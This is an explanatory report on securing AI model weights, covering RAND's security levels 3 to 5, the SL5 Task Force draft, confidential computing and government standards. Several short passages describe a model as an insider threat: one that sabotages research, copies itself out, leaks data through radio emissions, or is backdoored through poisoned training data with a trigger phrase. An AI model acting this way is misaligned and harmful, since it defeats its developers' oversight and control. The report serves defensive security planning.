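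The third option is an isolated room or network where engineers can do anything with the weights. The computers have no outside connections, their ports are disabled, and guards or other security measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving. People can still carry information out in their heads or on paper, but not much. RAND considers this option promising for the most flexible research, though it costs more than the others and is harder to expand.

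Many existing research tools fail all three tests. Popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) gives users full access to the weights. A developer moving to Level 3 has to rebuild some of these tools or use them only in isolation.

Some experts said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND compromised on limits that vary with the kind of access: 100 people for output-limited work, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. The experts were just as divided over limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought would be ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation above suggests that much depends on the actual numbers and on whether a company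 counts everyone's output together.

### One request to fine-tune a model

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune (further train) an unreleased model on 50,000 corrected programming answers. RAND lists controls but doesn't prescribe a workflow, so a company could run the following checks in a different order.

The company network first checks her laptop and lets it connect only if it has the required monitoring software, an encrypted disk and recent security updates. She then proves her identity with a physical security key, so a thief with only her password could not get past this step.

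Next, the system checks whether she has current permission to use the fine-tuning interface. At Level 3 nobody has persistent access, so the permission she used for her last project may have expired. She needs a concrete reason to renew it. This catches accounts that still have permissions only because nobody remembered to remove them.

She submits her data and chooses from settings the security team has already approved. If those are enough, no new code accesses the weights. If she wants her own loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the model's answers are, she has to change sensitive code. At least two people must authorize that change, and security staff must review it, before the code runs.

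The reviewers need to check whether the new function could leak the weights. RAND warns that an engineer who can run any loss function and see the result can use it to extract the model. For example, she could write a "loss" that returns the first weight, then one that returns the second, and so on. The two-person rule is useful only if she can't bypass it, so the company also has to remove shortcuts such as a button that forces a change through or a way to edit the files directly.

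Once approved, the job runs on the dedicated machines. RAND describes an interface with two functions. The first takes the training examples as lists of numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The researcher's program compares this output with the correct answers and calculates gradients, which show how the output should change to reduce the error. The second function takes those gradients, works backwards through the network, and returns gradients for the inputs. Neither function returns the weights. RAND doesn't explain how the weights get updated, but presumably the protected machines would do that internally.

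Throughout the job, automated monitoring looks for sudden increases in data leaving the system, unusually long connections and other departures from normal behaviour. It adds up her activity across sessions, so she can't avoid detection by taking a little at a time, and activity across users, in case an attacker spreads the work over many accounts. Staff inspect a sample of the traffic by hand. Fine-tuning legitimately produces long streams of numbers, so the company would need a good record of what ordinary jobs look like.

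The finished model is a new set of weights, about as large and as valuable as the original. The researcher can send it questions through an approved interface but doesn't receive the weights. If the company treats each fine-tuned version as a new copy, approving every one could become a serious burden. But RAND allows one approval to cover a fixed number of copies, which would help a laboratory that fine-tunes models every day.

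A researcher who has taken a bribe can still do her job and query the model. To steal the weights, she would need to find a flaw in the interface, or deceive or recruit the reviewers. An outsider controlling her laptop would face the same obstacles.

### Watching people and testing the defences

An insider-threat programme deals with the people behind those accounts. RAND calls for background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees also learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. That is encouraging, but the figure covers only insiders who were caught, and behaviour can look more suspicious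 in hindsight.

The company also tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, in the hope of deterring misuse. Where it can, it enforces its rules through software instead of relying on people to remember them. As an example of the mistakes people make, RAND cites the millions of emails they sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses.

To test these defences, the company hires specialists, called a red team, to attack the system. At Level 3, the team needs elite skills and enough money for complicated attacks. It also gets the system's design, its source code and an employee's credentials. The credentials let the team test what a dishonest employee could do, as well as the outer defences.

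RAND also recommends honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Employees have no reason to open the copy, so any attempt to do so raises an alarm. RAND includes honeypots even though many experts consider them ineffective.

The last requirement is two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Red teams test them separately, and RAND counts a failure of either layer as a failure of the system's security, even if the other would have stopped the thief. If each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail only 1 percent of the time. But if one administrator's account controls both layers, a thief who steals that account can defeat both, so the second layer adds little protection.

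### RAND's 2026 standard for Level 3

The 2024 list is hard to audit. It calls for "substantial funding" for red teams, "effective" honeypots, and frequent searches for intruders, with hourly searches given only as an example. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. The list also refers to a Defense Department certification whose requirements for the relevant level were still unfinished. RAND never offered the benchmark as a compliance scheme, so none of this was an oversight.

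RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 25, 2026) sets out a standardised framework for reaching that goal, with 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The controls are still meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. Companies can introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

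Controls in NIST's catalogue are separate, numbered requirements, and many leave a blank for a value such as a time limit. An assessor can ask for evidence of each one. If a standard sets these values, two companies can't both claim to comply while using very different ones. The assessor must still test whether the controls work, because a company can document an approval process whose reviewers approve everything.

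RAND's 2024 tables list just over 100 measures for Levels 1 to 3 combined, but some contain many requirements, and one includes an entire NIST standard, SP 800-171. Much of the increase to 262 controls may come from splitting broad measures into separate ones, so Level 3 has not necessarily become much more demanding.

The number of attack vectors has changed less. About 30 scored above 1 for this class of attacker in 2024, compared with 31 in the new standard. The two counts may use different thresholds, so any increase is weak evidence that criminals and insiders have become more capable.

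RAND's use of SP 800-53 also makes its work easier to compare with other standards, such as the SL5 Task Force's draft for Level 5, which adapts the same catalogue. At a workshop on AI data centres in July, NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on RAND's Level 3 standard immediately after one on the Task Force's draft, though this does not mean NIST endorses either.

General controls do not always suit AI hardware. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also recommends starting with the controls for high-impact systems in NIST's catalogue. But it advises operators to document where the fast links between AI chips, and the networks used to manage them, need substitute controls. A rule written for an office server may be impossible to apply to those links, or may slow down the training run.

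## Level 4: protection against standard state operations

A state agency can keep a stock of zero-days for software that nearly everyone uses, so it doesn't have to wait for a company to miss an update. In RAND's example, OpenSSL, a leading library for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. An agency that found each of them two years early would have held between four and five at a time on average, in that library alone. This is a rough guide, since not every severe flaw lets an intruder in. The experts also disagreed widely about who has zero-days in such numbers.

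A company aiming for Level 4 therefore has to assume that the attacker can take over any ordinary server within reach. At the most critical points, RAND no longer trusts software guarantees or general-purpose hardware. A general-purpose server runs any program loaded onto it, so one flaw can give an intruder full control, but a software flaw can't change a rule built into a simple circuit. Any remaining critical software should be small enough for people to check thoroughly, often by hand.

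### Four layers, if they fail separately

Level 4 also doubles the number of independent security layers, from two to four, because a better attacker calls for more layers. Suppose, as in the Level 3 example, that a criminal gang defeats each layer 10 percent of the time and so gets through two layers 1 percent of the time. A state agency that defeats each layer 32 percent of the time would get through two layers about 10 percent of the time and four layers about 1 percent of the time (0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01). These percentages are invented, and RAND doesn't derive the number of layers this way.

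Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if the layers fail independently. If each of four independent layers fails 10 percent of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If there is also a 2 percent chance that a single event defeats all four, the chance of total failure becomes 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001), or about 2.01 percent, which is about 200 times as high. Over ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1 percent to 18 percent. Four more layers with the same shared weakness would barely help, because the 2 percent chance would remain.

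Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. Two layers may share an administrator's account, run on the same operating system or get their updates from the same server. They may also come from one supplier whose products an attacker has already tampered with. To address the supplier problem on links between a developer's sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. Even then, both manufacturers might use the same chip or copy the same code. Variety also adds risk, because staff who manage several unfamiliar products are more likely to set one up wrongly.

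A layer also protects only against the attack routes it covers. A cap on network traffic won't stop a thief who carries out a disk, so a company could have four layers against hackers but only one against burglars. RAND doesn't name the four layers, but each has to stop an attack on its own, so a company should count them separately for each route.

### Isolated machines and narrow connections

At Level 4, the machines that hold weights are part of a protected setup that is physically separate from everything else. The setup can be a single server or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, the developer's own offices count as outside it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet this requirement, though a custom arrangement might.

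The developer needs at least a room of its own, because the machines that hold the weights must not share one with untrusted devices. The machines also must not be visible through a window or separated from strangers by only a thin wall. Technicians remove the machines' cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and may fill the USB ports with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them. Guards and electronic systems must prevent even two people working together from reaching the machines without further approval.

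Every connection to the outside passes through specialised hardware. RAND suggests a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the owner configures, or, for stable uses, an application-specific chip, whose circuits the manufacturer fixes permanently. The device accepts requests for the model's answers, and for training if necessary, but can't run arbitrary programs. Hardware also limits how much data can leave. An intruder who controlled the entire office network could then query the model but would have no command for copying the weights. The company would still have to guard the configuration of a programmable chip, since changing it could add such a command.

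Level 3 already requires two people to approve changes to the code that controls access to the weights. An intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change and approve it a minute later. Level 4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, in which other people can notice the change and block it. Software enforces this delay, so it is weaker than the hardware measures, and it achieves little if nobody looks at the changes.

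An intruder will also want to erase the record of the attack. RAND suggests sending the logs to an otherwise isolated network through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Someone who controls the sending machine might add false entries, but can't use that link to edit old ones.

Monitoring is also stricter than at Level 3, where software looks for unusual behaviour. At Level 4, every communication must match one of a small number of patterns that the security team already understands, and anything else raises an alert. RAND accepts that a company may not manage this everywhere and will have to decide which systems to protect first.

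A strict allowlist applies the same idea to programs. Devices with access run only the applications on the list, and the security team reviews each one before adding it. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to do a lot of work to secure one, or build its own.

Level 4 also requires an audit of the source code for firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware. In 2024, RAND described network cards and GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, as a particularly large gap. The gap matters for GPUs because the weights have to be readable on the GPU.

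### Employees, investors and testers

A state can send a trained candidate to apply for a job, so Level 4 extends the insider programme in two tiers. Everyone with access to the company's internal network or code comes under a programme like the one the US government requires for handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under one closer to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. That would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies, which a company can't arrange alone.

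RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests. It is unclear how well these predict who will steal, though at least some kinds have deterred misconduct. Employees need instructions for reporting suspicions outside the company too, for example to the FBI, in case the suspect is a senior company official.

For vetting investors and other people with influence, RAND points to an American defence agency's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence. The agency wrote them for a different purpose, but they can help a company decide which roles and relationships to check.

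The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with practical experience of capable state attackers. Some must be able to find important zero-days. The team can veto product decisions that might weaken security, even commercially important ones, so the rest of the company bears some of the burden.

The outside red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Some tests start inside the protected setup, on the assumption that an attacker has already got in. In one, a program continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In another, a human team starts at the server holding the weights and looks for less obvious ways out. RAND also asks for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, part of the US government's security programme for cloud services.

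Expert support for the Level 4 list is weaker than for the lower levels. Some experts thought the Level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. However, RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was an important next step.

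### Keeping weights encrypted until they reach the chip

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while a chip is using them. AI accelerators, such as GPUs, usually work under a host, the server's main processor and operating system. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the host can read the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing puts the weights in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that neither the host nor its administrators can read.

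Thiergart and colleagues set out what an accelerator needs for this in their draft for Level 5, and RAND's conditions for Level 4 cover much of the same ground. Put together, the process works roughly as follows:

1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that others should be unable to forge. The chip also checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and rejects any other version.
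2. **Attestation.** As it starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the record with its own key. The developer's systems check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the approved versions.
3. **Release of the key.** If both are correct, the developer's key server sends the key for the weights in a form that only this chip can read. RAND wants something stricter, in which the protected environment generates the key and never releases it. That leaves no copy on a server for someone to steal, but presumably makes it harder to move the weights to another chip.
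4. **Decryption inside the chip.** The accelerator first shuts the host out of the relevant memory and only then decrypts the weights. It runs only signed code. Large models are spread over many accelerators, so the chips also encrypt whatever they send one another.
5. **Re-encryption on the way out.** The accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host back into that memory. The code may output the model's answer, but never the weights or their key.

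Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. If the auditors missed a flaw, the chip will correctly attest to the flawed version.

Pieces of code that are harmless on their own can leak weights in combination. One approved operation might copy a block of numbers and another might prepare a block of numbers for output. A compromised host could run them in sequence to extract the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest having the firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or merging operations into larger units verified as safe. A developer could merge operations without a chip maker's help, though this might complicate its software.

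### What the hardware of late 2026 provides

RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", because in mid-2024 the GPU versions were new and possibly not ready for production. Speed no longer looks like a serious obstacle, at least for running a trained model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted path between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 percent and barely slows one with 70 billion.

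The accelerator can't yet protect itself without help from the main processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as typically relying on a trusted environment in that processor, which is made by a company such as Intel or AMD. Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell, the next generation, has the same dependence for isolating memory and checking code. A zero-day in the processor's trusted environment could therefore expose weights on a GPU that has no flaw of its own, so a company should count the two as a single independent layer of protection.

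Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer who mainly wants to keep a cloud provider's administrators away from its data, but it does not meet RAND's first condition for Level 4, that the trusted environment must resist physical attack.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, closes part of the gap. VentureBeat reports that its NVL72 rack encrypts every data path across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. The encryption should defeat someone who taps a connection between chips, but the chips themselves may still be vulnerable to an attacker who opens them.

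The rack's processors are NVIDIA's own and have confidential computing features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. They remain inside the trusted boundary, so the accelerator may still depend on them. Having one supplier for both may make the system easier to verify, but a flaw or backdoor at that supplier could affect both.

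Few developers can have much of this hardware yet. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) reported in March that the chips were in full production, with shipping planned for the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but that doesn't mean frontier developers use it to protect weights they keep there.

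NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that customers can protect a model with "a few keystrokes" and no changes to their code. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. There is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, and managing keys across a large fleet is complicated. Security staff also need ways to monitor systems and investigate incidents without looking inside the protected environment.

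The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority for AI security. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, but these projects concern inference. Training has received less attention, although its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved along the way, can represent months of computing. A developer that introduces confidential computing only when it releases a model leaves those checkpoints without this protection during training.

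## Level 5: protection against top-priority state operations

In 2024, RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach Level 5. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would first have to develop several of the measures it listed, and would probably need help from national security agencies to implement them all.

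Level 5 requires a developer to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. For hardware, RAND suggests that the same community could provide a short list of trusted manufacturers. A company can't easily find out for itself which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has penetrated. Researchers who wrote the RAND report have since proposed a national sprint towards Level 5 in an essay for the American think tank IFP.

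### What RAND's list demands

At Level 5, the weights may exist only on a network with almost no outside connections or on a tamper-resistant device of a kind that nobody had built when RAND wrote its list. RAND expected training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to happen inside the isolated network.

Taking anything out of that network, even a printed page, should be rare and require approval from several people. RAND caps the total at 50 gigabytes a month and suggests optical discs, which are easy to destroy. Each storage device should hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Someone could still take out all of that model's weights in 20 months without exceeding the cap, so the cap is only useful if the reviewers also check what is being taken out.

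Outside connections to the isolated network are allowed only where a live service can't run without them. All other access must be in person, and nobody may work on site alone, whatever their rank. Several armed guards protect the site at all times. Staff inspect every device, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden electronics or replaced cables.

RAND also calls for formal verification of the hardware that the weights' security depends on. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. A proof doesn't show that the specification was right, or that the factory built the chip as designed.

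Some of the other measures would be painful for a business. If the company loses a key that protects the weights, it permanently loses the data, because any recovery procedure would give an attacker a second way in. If a live service fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault. The time a calculation takes must not depend on the values of the weights, because an attacker could learn about them by timing the answers. Executives and employees who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which should make them harder to threaten or extort.

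Level 5 doubles the number of independent security layers again, to eight, because RAND expects these attackers to frequently produce zero-days and unexpected methods. If the layers fail independently, an attacker with a 56 percent chance of defeating each one has about a 1 percent chance of defeating all eight (0.56⁸ ≈ 0.01). Finding eight layers with no shared weakness may be harder than building any one of them.

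### A draft standard that starts with the slowest work

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn this level into something a developer could build. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart described it as a cross-industry group of around 40 people. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100 people. In its draft standard, the group thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being named does not imply endorsement.

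The Task Force wants American developers to be able to activate Level 5 within six months of deciding to, and it hopes to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, writes on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present course, AI research will likely be automated before anyone reaches Level 5.

Version 0.1 of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can install new software in weeks, but it can't easily add radio shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a finished chip. The draft has 43 controls from ten families of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, compared with 262 in RAND's standard for Level 3. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which later versions of the draft will list, so the lower number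 doesn't make Level 5 easier to reach.

The draft has a broader aim than RAND's 2024 list, which deals only with theft. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent sabotage and to protect research software, the data that go into a model and the answers it gives. They treat a model as an insider threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. This version has no measures specifically against such models, but many defences against states would also hinder them.

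### Why the draft doesn't suit a public service

Level 5 is meant mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a developer uses its best model mostly internally, so the people and programs that use the model can all be inside one isolated network with no components that the public can reach.

A company serving the public, by contrast, has to accept requests from strangers at any hour and run copies of the model close to its customers. It could keep its best model internal and sell a weaker one, but the draft would then protect only the internal model.

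The draft applies to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the company sets itself. A company that found the rules too expensive for its main product could exempt that product by setting the threshold just above its capabilities.

### One isolated network inside another

Thiergart and colleagues propose an outer network, the SL5 Network, and one or more weight enclaves inside it. The outer network can include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links, but has no connection to any outside network. Each weight enclave stays within a single building. The work is divided as follows:

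| Place | What happens there | What software may run |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Screening of data arriving from outside | Screening tools |
| SL5 Network | Prototyping, experiments written and run by AI models, use of lower-risk models | Code that has not had a full human review, in confined machines with few privileges |
| Weight enclave | Training, running, fine-tuning and studying the inner workings of covered models | Only code that staff have tested and signed |

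Suppose a covered model in an enclave proposes a faster way to train other models. It sends a short plan to the outer network, where less capable models can turn it into code and try it out. If the method works and the company wants to use it on the covered model, staff test the code, sign it and send it into the enclave. Researchers can move quickly in most of their experiments and have to slow down only for work inside the enclave, where the weights are kept.

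Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so outputs should be short. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combining many results into a summary. The limit protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs people need.

The draft is more flexible than RAND about where people work. RAND wants most people to come to the isolated network in person, while the draft lets a researcher in a San Francisco office send questions to a model in a distant data centre. But the draft is stricter about outside connections and forbids even those that RAND would allow for a live service.

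The outer network still needs serious protection because it contains research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. The draft classes these as critical assets. A harmful program that escaped its confined machine on this network could do a lot of damage even if it didn't reach the weights.

### Why only signed code runs beside the weights

Encryption can't protect the weights from a program that calculates with them, because that program has to read them. An attacker who could run their own program in the enclave would have the same access. The draft therefore requires a strict allowlist, as RAND does at Level 4.

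The machine recognises an approved program by its digital signature. After testing a program, the developer signs it with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature before running it. Changing even one character of the program invalidates the signature. The signature requirement covers the small operations that run on the AI chips as well as complete applications.

Engineers also can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This is likely to be hardest on interpretability researchers, who often try a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. Under the draft, each new attempt that touches a covered model's weights would have to wait for testing and a signature, unless an already approved tool can do it.

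A careless or bribed reviewer can still approve bad code, so operations involving covered models or the keys that protect them require two authorized people. For work with the weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of the company's five clearance levels.

### Chips, buildings and people

No current AI chip meets all the draft's requirements for protecting weights, so developers have to put those requirements into purchase contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. On delivery, the developer tests a sample to check, for example, that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor.

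The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and people enter through a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed. To block side-channel attacks, the racks that run covered models have their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's radio signals to send out messages.

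The company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND asks for at Level 3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring for people in the most sensitive jobs.

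The March version's rules would be hard to apply to ordinary researchers. Every computer on the SL5 Network has to be in a protected room, and only people with the highest level of clearance may enter those rooms without an escort. That level is for the small group that looks after the weights, so an ordinary researcher would need either the same clearance or an escort who has it, all day. Unless a later version changes this, a developer would have to clear far more people at the highest level than the draft seems to intend, or accept very slow research.

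The supply chain rules require developers to look for counterfeit parts and signs of tampering, and to pass security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. What's new is that the draft also treats incoming data as a supply, since a text file can carry an attack just as a network card can.

### What the draft leaves open

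Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge three important problems they haven't solved. The first is whether a private company can vet its employees well enough. It can't search government intelligence records, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors employees. They describe the programme in their draft as the closest a company can come to a government clearance, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Gekker and colleagues found some support for government involvement among the experts they consulted, who ranked government-backed background checks for AI staff tenth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

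Another problem is that developers behind an air gap still have to bring in fresh text, code and images for training. An attacker can plant examples in this data that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. If the company uses the model to do its research, the model could then sabotage that research from inside the air gap.

The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated tools have checked it, and to have people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The amount of data also makes it hard to review everything the tools flag. If a developer screened a billion documents with a tool that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, people would have about a million harmless documents to review. At a minute each, that would take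 one person more than eight years of full-time work. The draft lets developers review a sample instead, at the risk of missing some attacks.

The last of the three questions is whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

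When several sites train a model together, they repeatedly exchange updates. An update normally has one number for every weight, which makes it about as large as the model. A data limit strict enough to stop the weights from leaving a site would therefore also block the updates, unless the developer can compress them enormously. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one exchange a day by disk, but they call this speculative. Until someone finds a better method, a developer following the draft would probably have to train each covered model in one place.

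### Secure hardware modules for models in public use

For models that serve customers, RAND suggests replacing the isolated network with a device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for copying it. The device would be similar to a hardware security module, which stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities protect their most important keys with these modules while still providing a worldwide service.

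An intruder who took over the server around such a device could send questions and read answers, as a customer can, but couldn't read the weights. RAND expects every live copy of the model to run in one of these modules. The developer would load the weights onto the modules inside the isolated network, and the modules would be the only storage devices allowed to leave that network with weights on them.

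In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues called for much the same thing under the name *secure weight module*. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND report and the 2026 agenda, so the second call isn't fully independent of the first. The agenda's expert panel ranked the module eighth in importance for AI security, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

The module would differ from today's confidential computing systems mainly in having far fewer components. Even an advanced confidential computing system relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues want to remove the operating system, the drivers and the ability to run general programs, leaving only circuits that perform the steps a language model needs to produce an answer. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, separate from the memory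 for questions and answers, and a separate monitor would stop the chip if it did anything unexpected. A chip this limited might be simple enough to verify formally, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip with billions of transistors.

A module that protects model weights would be far more complicated than the devices that protect cryptographic keys. The modules running one large model would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. RAND also asked how a company could copy weights from one module to another when demand rises, and how freely researchers could fine-tune a model without being able to extract it. RAND said in 2024 that it had avoided measures that needed new research, but these questions suggest it didn't entirely succeed.

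Protecting the box against a state that can take it apart requires a separate research project. Leading firms estimated this would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest it should slow a model down by less than about 10 percent. Developers also have to decide who controls the keys used to encrypt the weights and to prove that a module is genuine. In today's confidential computing, the hardware manufacturer usually controls these keys, which may not be acceptable for a device meant to protect a country's most valuable models.

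Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because it would still have to give answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less information with each answer, adding a little noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They consider the problem unsolved for many uses of AI and say developers have to solve it before they get the full benefit of the module.

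## What classified-information and defence standards contribute

From Level 3 upwards, the lists in RAND (2024) refer to security standards that the US government already applies to its contractors, cloud suppliers and intelligence staff. RAND offers these standards as guidance, like everything else on its lists. Thiergart and colleagues' draft for Level 5 relies more heavily on government rules.

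The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. Some intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only if they have been admitted to its compartment.

| RAND level | Standard | Original purpose | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors' systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | RAND includes its measures |
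| SL3 | CMMC 2.0 Level 3, a Defense Department certification | The same information, against persistent and capable attackers | RAND planned to include its measures once the department had finished them |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data | RAND includes its controls |
| SL5 | Rules for Top Secret/SCI | The most sensitive intelligence | RAND asks for equivalent protection |
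| SL5 | Defense Department Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Cloud services that handle Secret information | Starting point for the full Level 5 standard |
| SL5 | CNSSI 1253 | Choosing controls for national security systems | Part of IL6 |

The standards for Levels 3 and 4 deal with unclassified information. For Level 4, where the attacker is a state agency and these standards alone seem weak, RAND's list adds many other measures. A cloud service that met only FedRAMP High would fall well short of Level 4.

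According to the unsigned online *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information and a set of additions called FedRAMP+. Where two of these conflict, the one later in the list takes precedence. IL6 covers Secret information, a step below the Top Secret/SCI protection that RAND wants. Thiergart and colleagues make up part of the difference by taking their building rules from the standard for SCI rooms.

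### A room built to ICD 705

Intelligence Community Directive 705, in force since 2010, governs the rooms where people may read or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also keeps conversations from being overheard. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be sealed shut and shielded against radio signals and viewing from outside. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave exploitable gaps.

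Sensors cover every way in and detect movement inside. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material lies in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. An AI data centre runs all night with its weights loaded, so the five-minute limit seems the relevant one. Fences and guarded outer areas should give the guards warning before an intruder reaches the room.

Thiergart and colleagues call such rooms Red Zones. A developer worried only about theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of the directive's rules than one also worried about sabotage or the loss of research ideas. The draft suggests that the directive may need updating for AI. The NIST (2026) agenda for the July workshop lists a talk on "AI705", an overlay that one of the draft's authors is preparing for this purpose.

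The draft leaves out an important part of the government system, the accreditation of ordinary SCI rooms by a government authority. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify a Red Zone, even though the company wants to start using the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

### Stopping leaks through radio signals and cables

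TEMPEST is the US government's name for information leaks through a machine's radio signals and power use, and for the measures against them. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck, whose paper RAND cites, showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its emissions.

RAND's Level 4 covers only the simplest of these attacks, while Level 5 adds measures such as deliberate noise and time delays. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires metal shielding around the room, power conditioning so the supply line carries no useful signal, and wired connections for all equipment. The extra shielding around the racks must work from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, though the draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough.

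These measures probably matter more for encryption keys than for the weights themselves. A one-terabyte file holds about 31 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key, so a faint signal that would take far too long to leak the file could leak the key quickly. A thief who had the key would then need only an encrypted copy of the weights to recover them.

Shielding an AI data centre is also harder than shielding an office, because the racks need a great deal of power and cooling, and every cable or pipe that supplies them has to pass through the barrier without weakening it. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share.

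Data that leave the building need encryption. Where Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, the second encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who defeats one must still defeat the other. This requirement comes from the "Rule of Two" that the National Security Agency (NSA) applies when agencies use commercial products to protect classified data.

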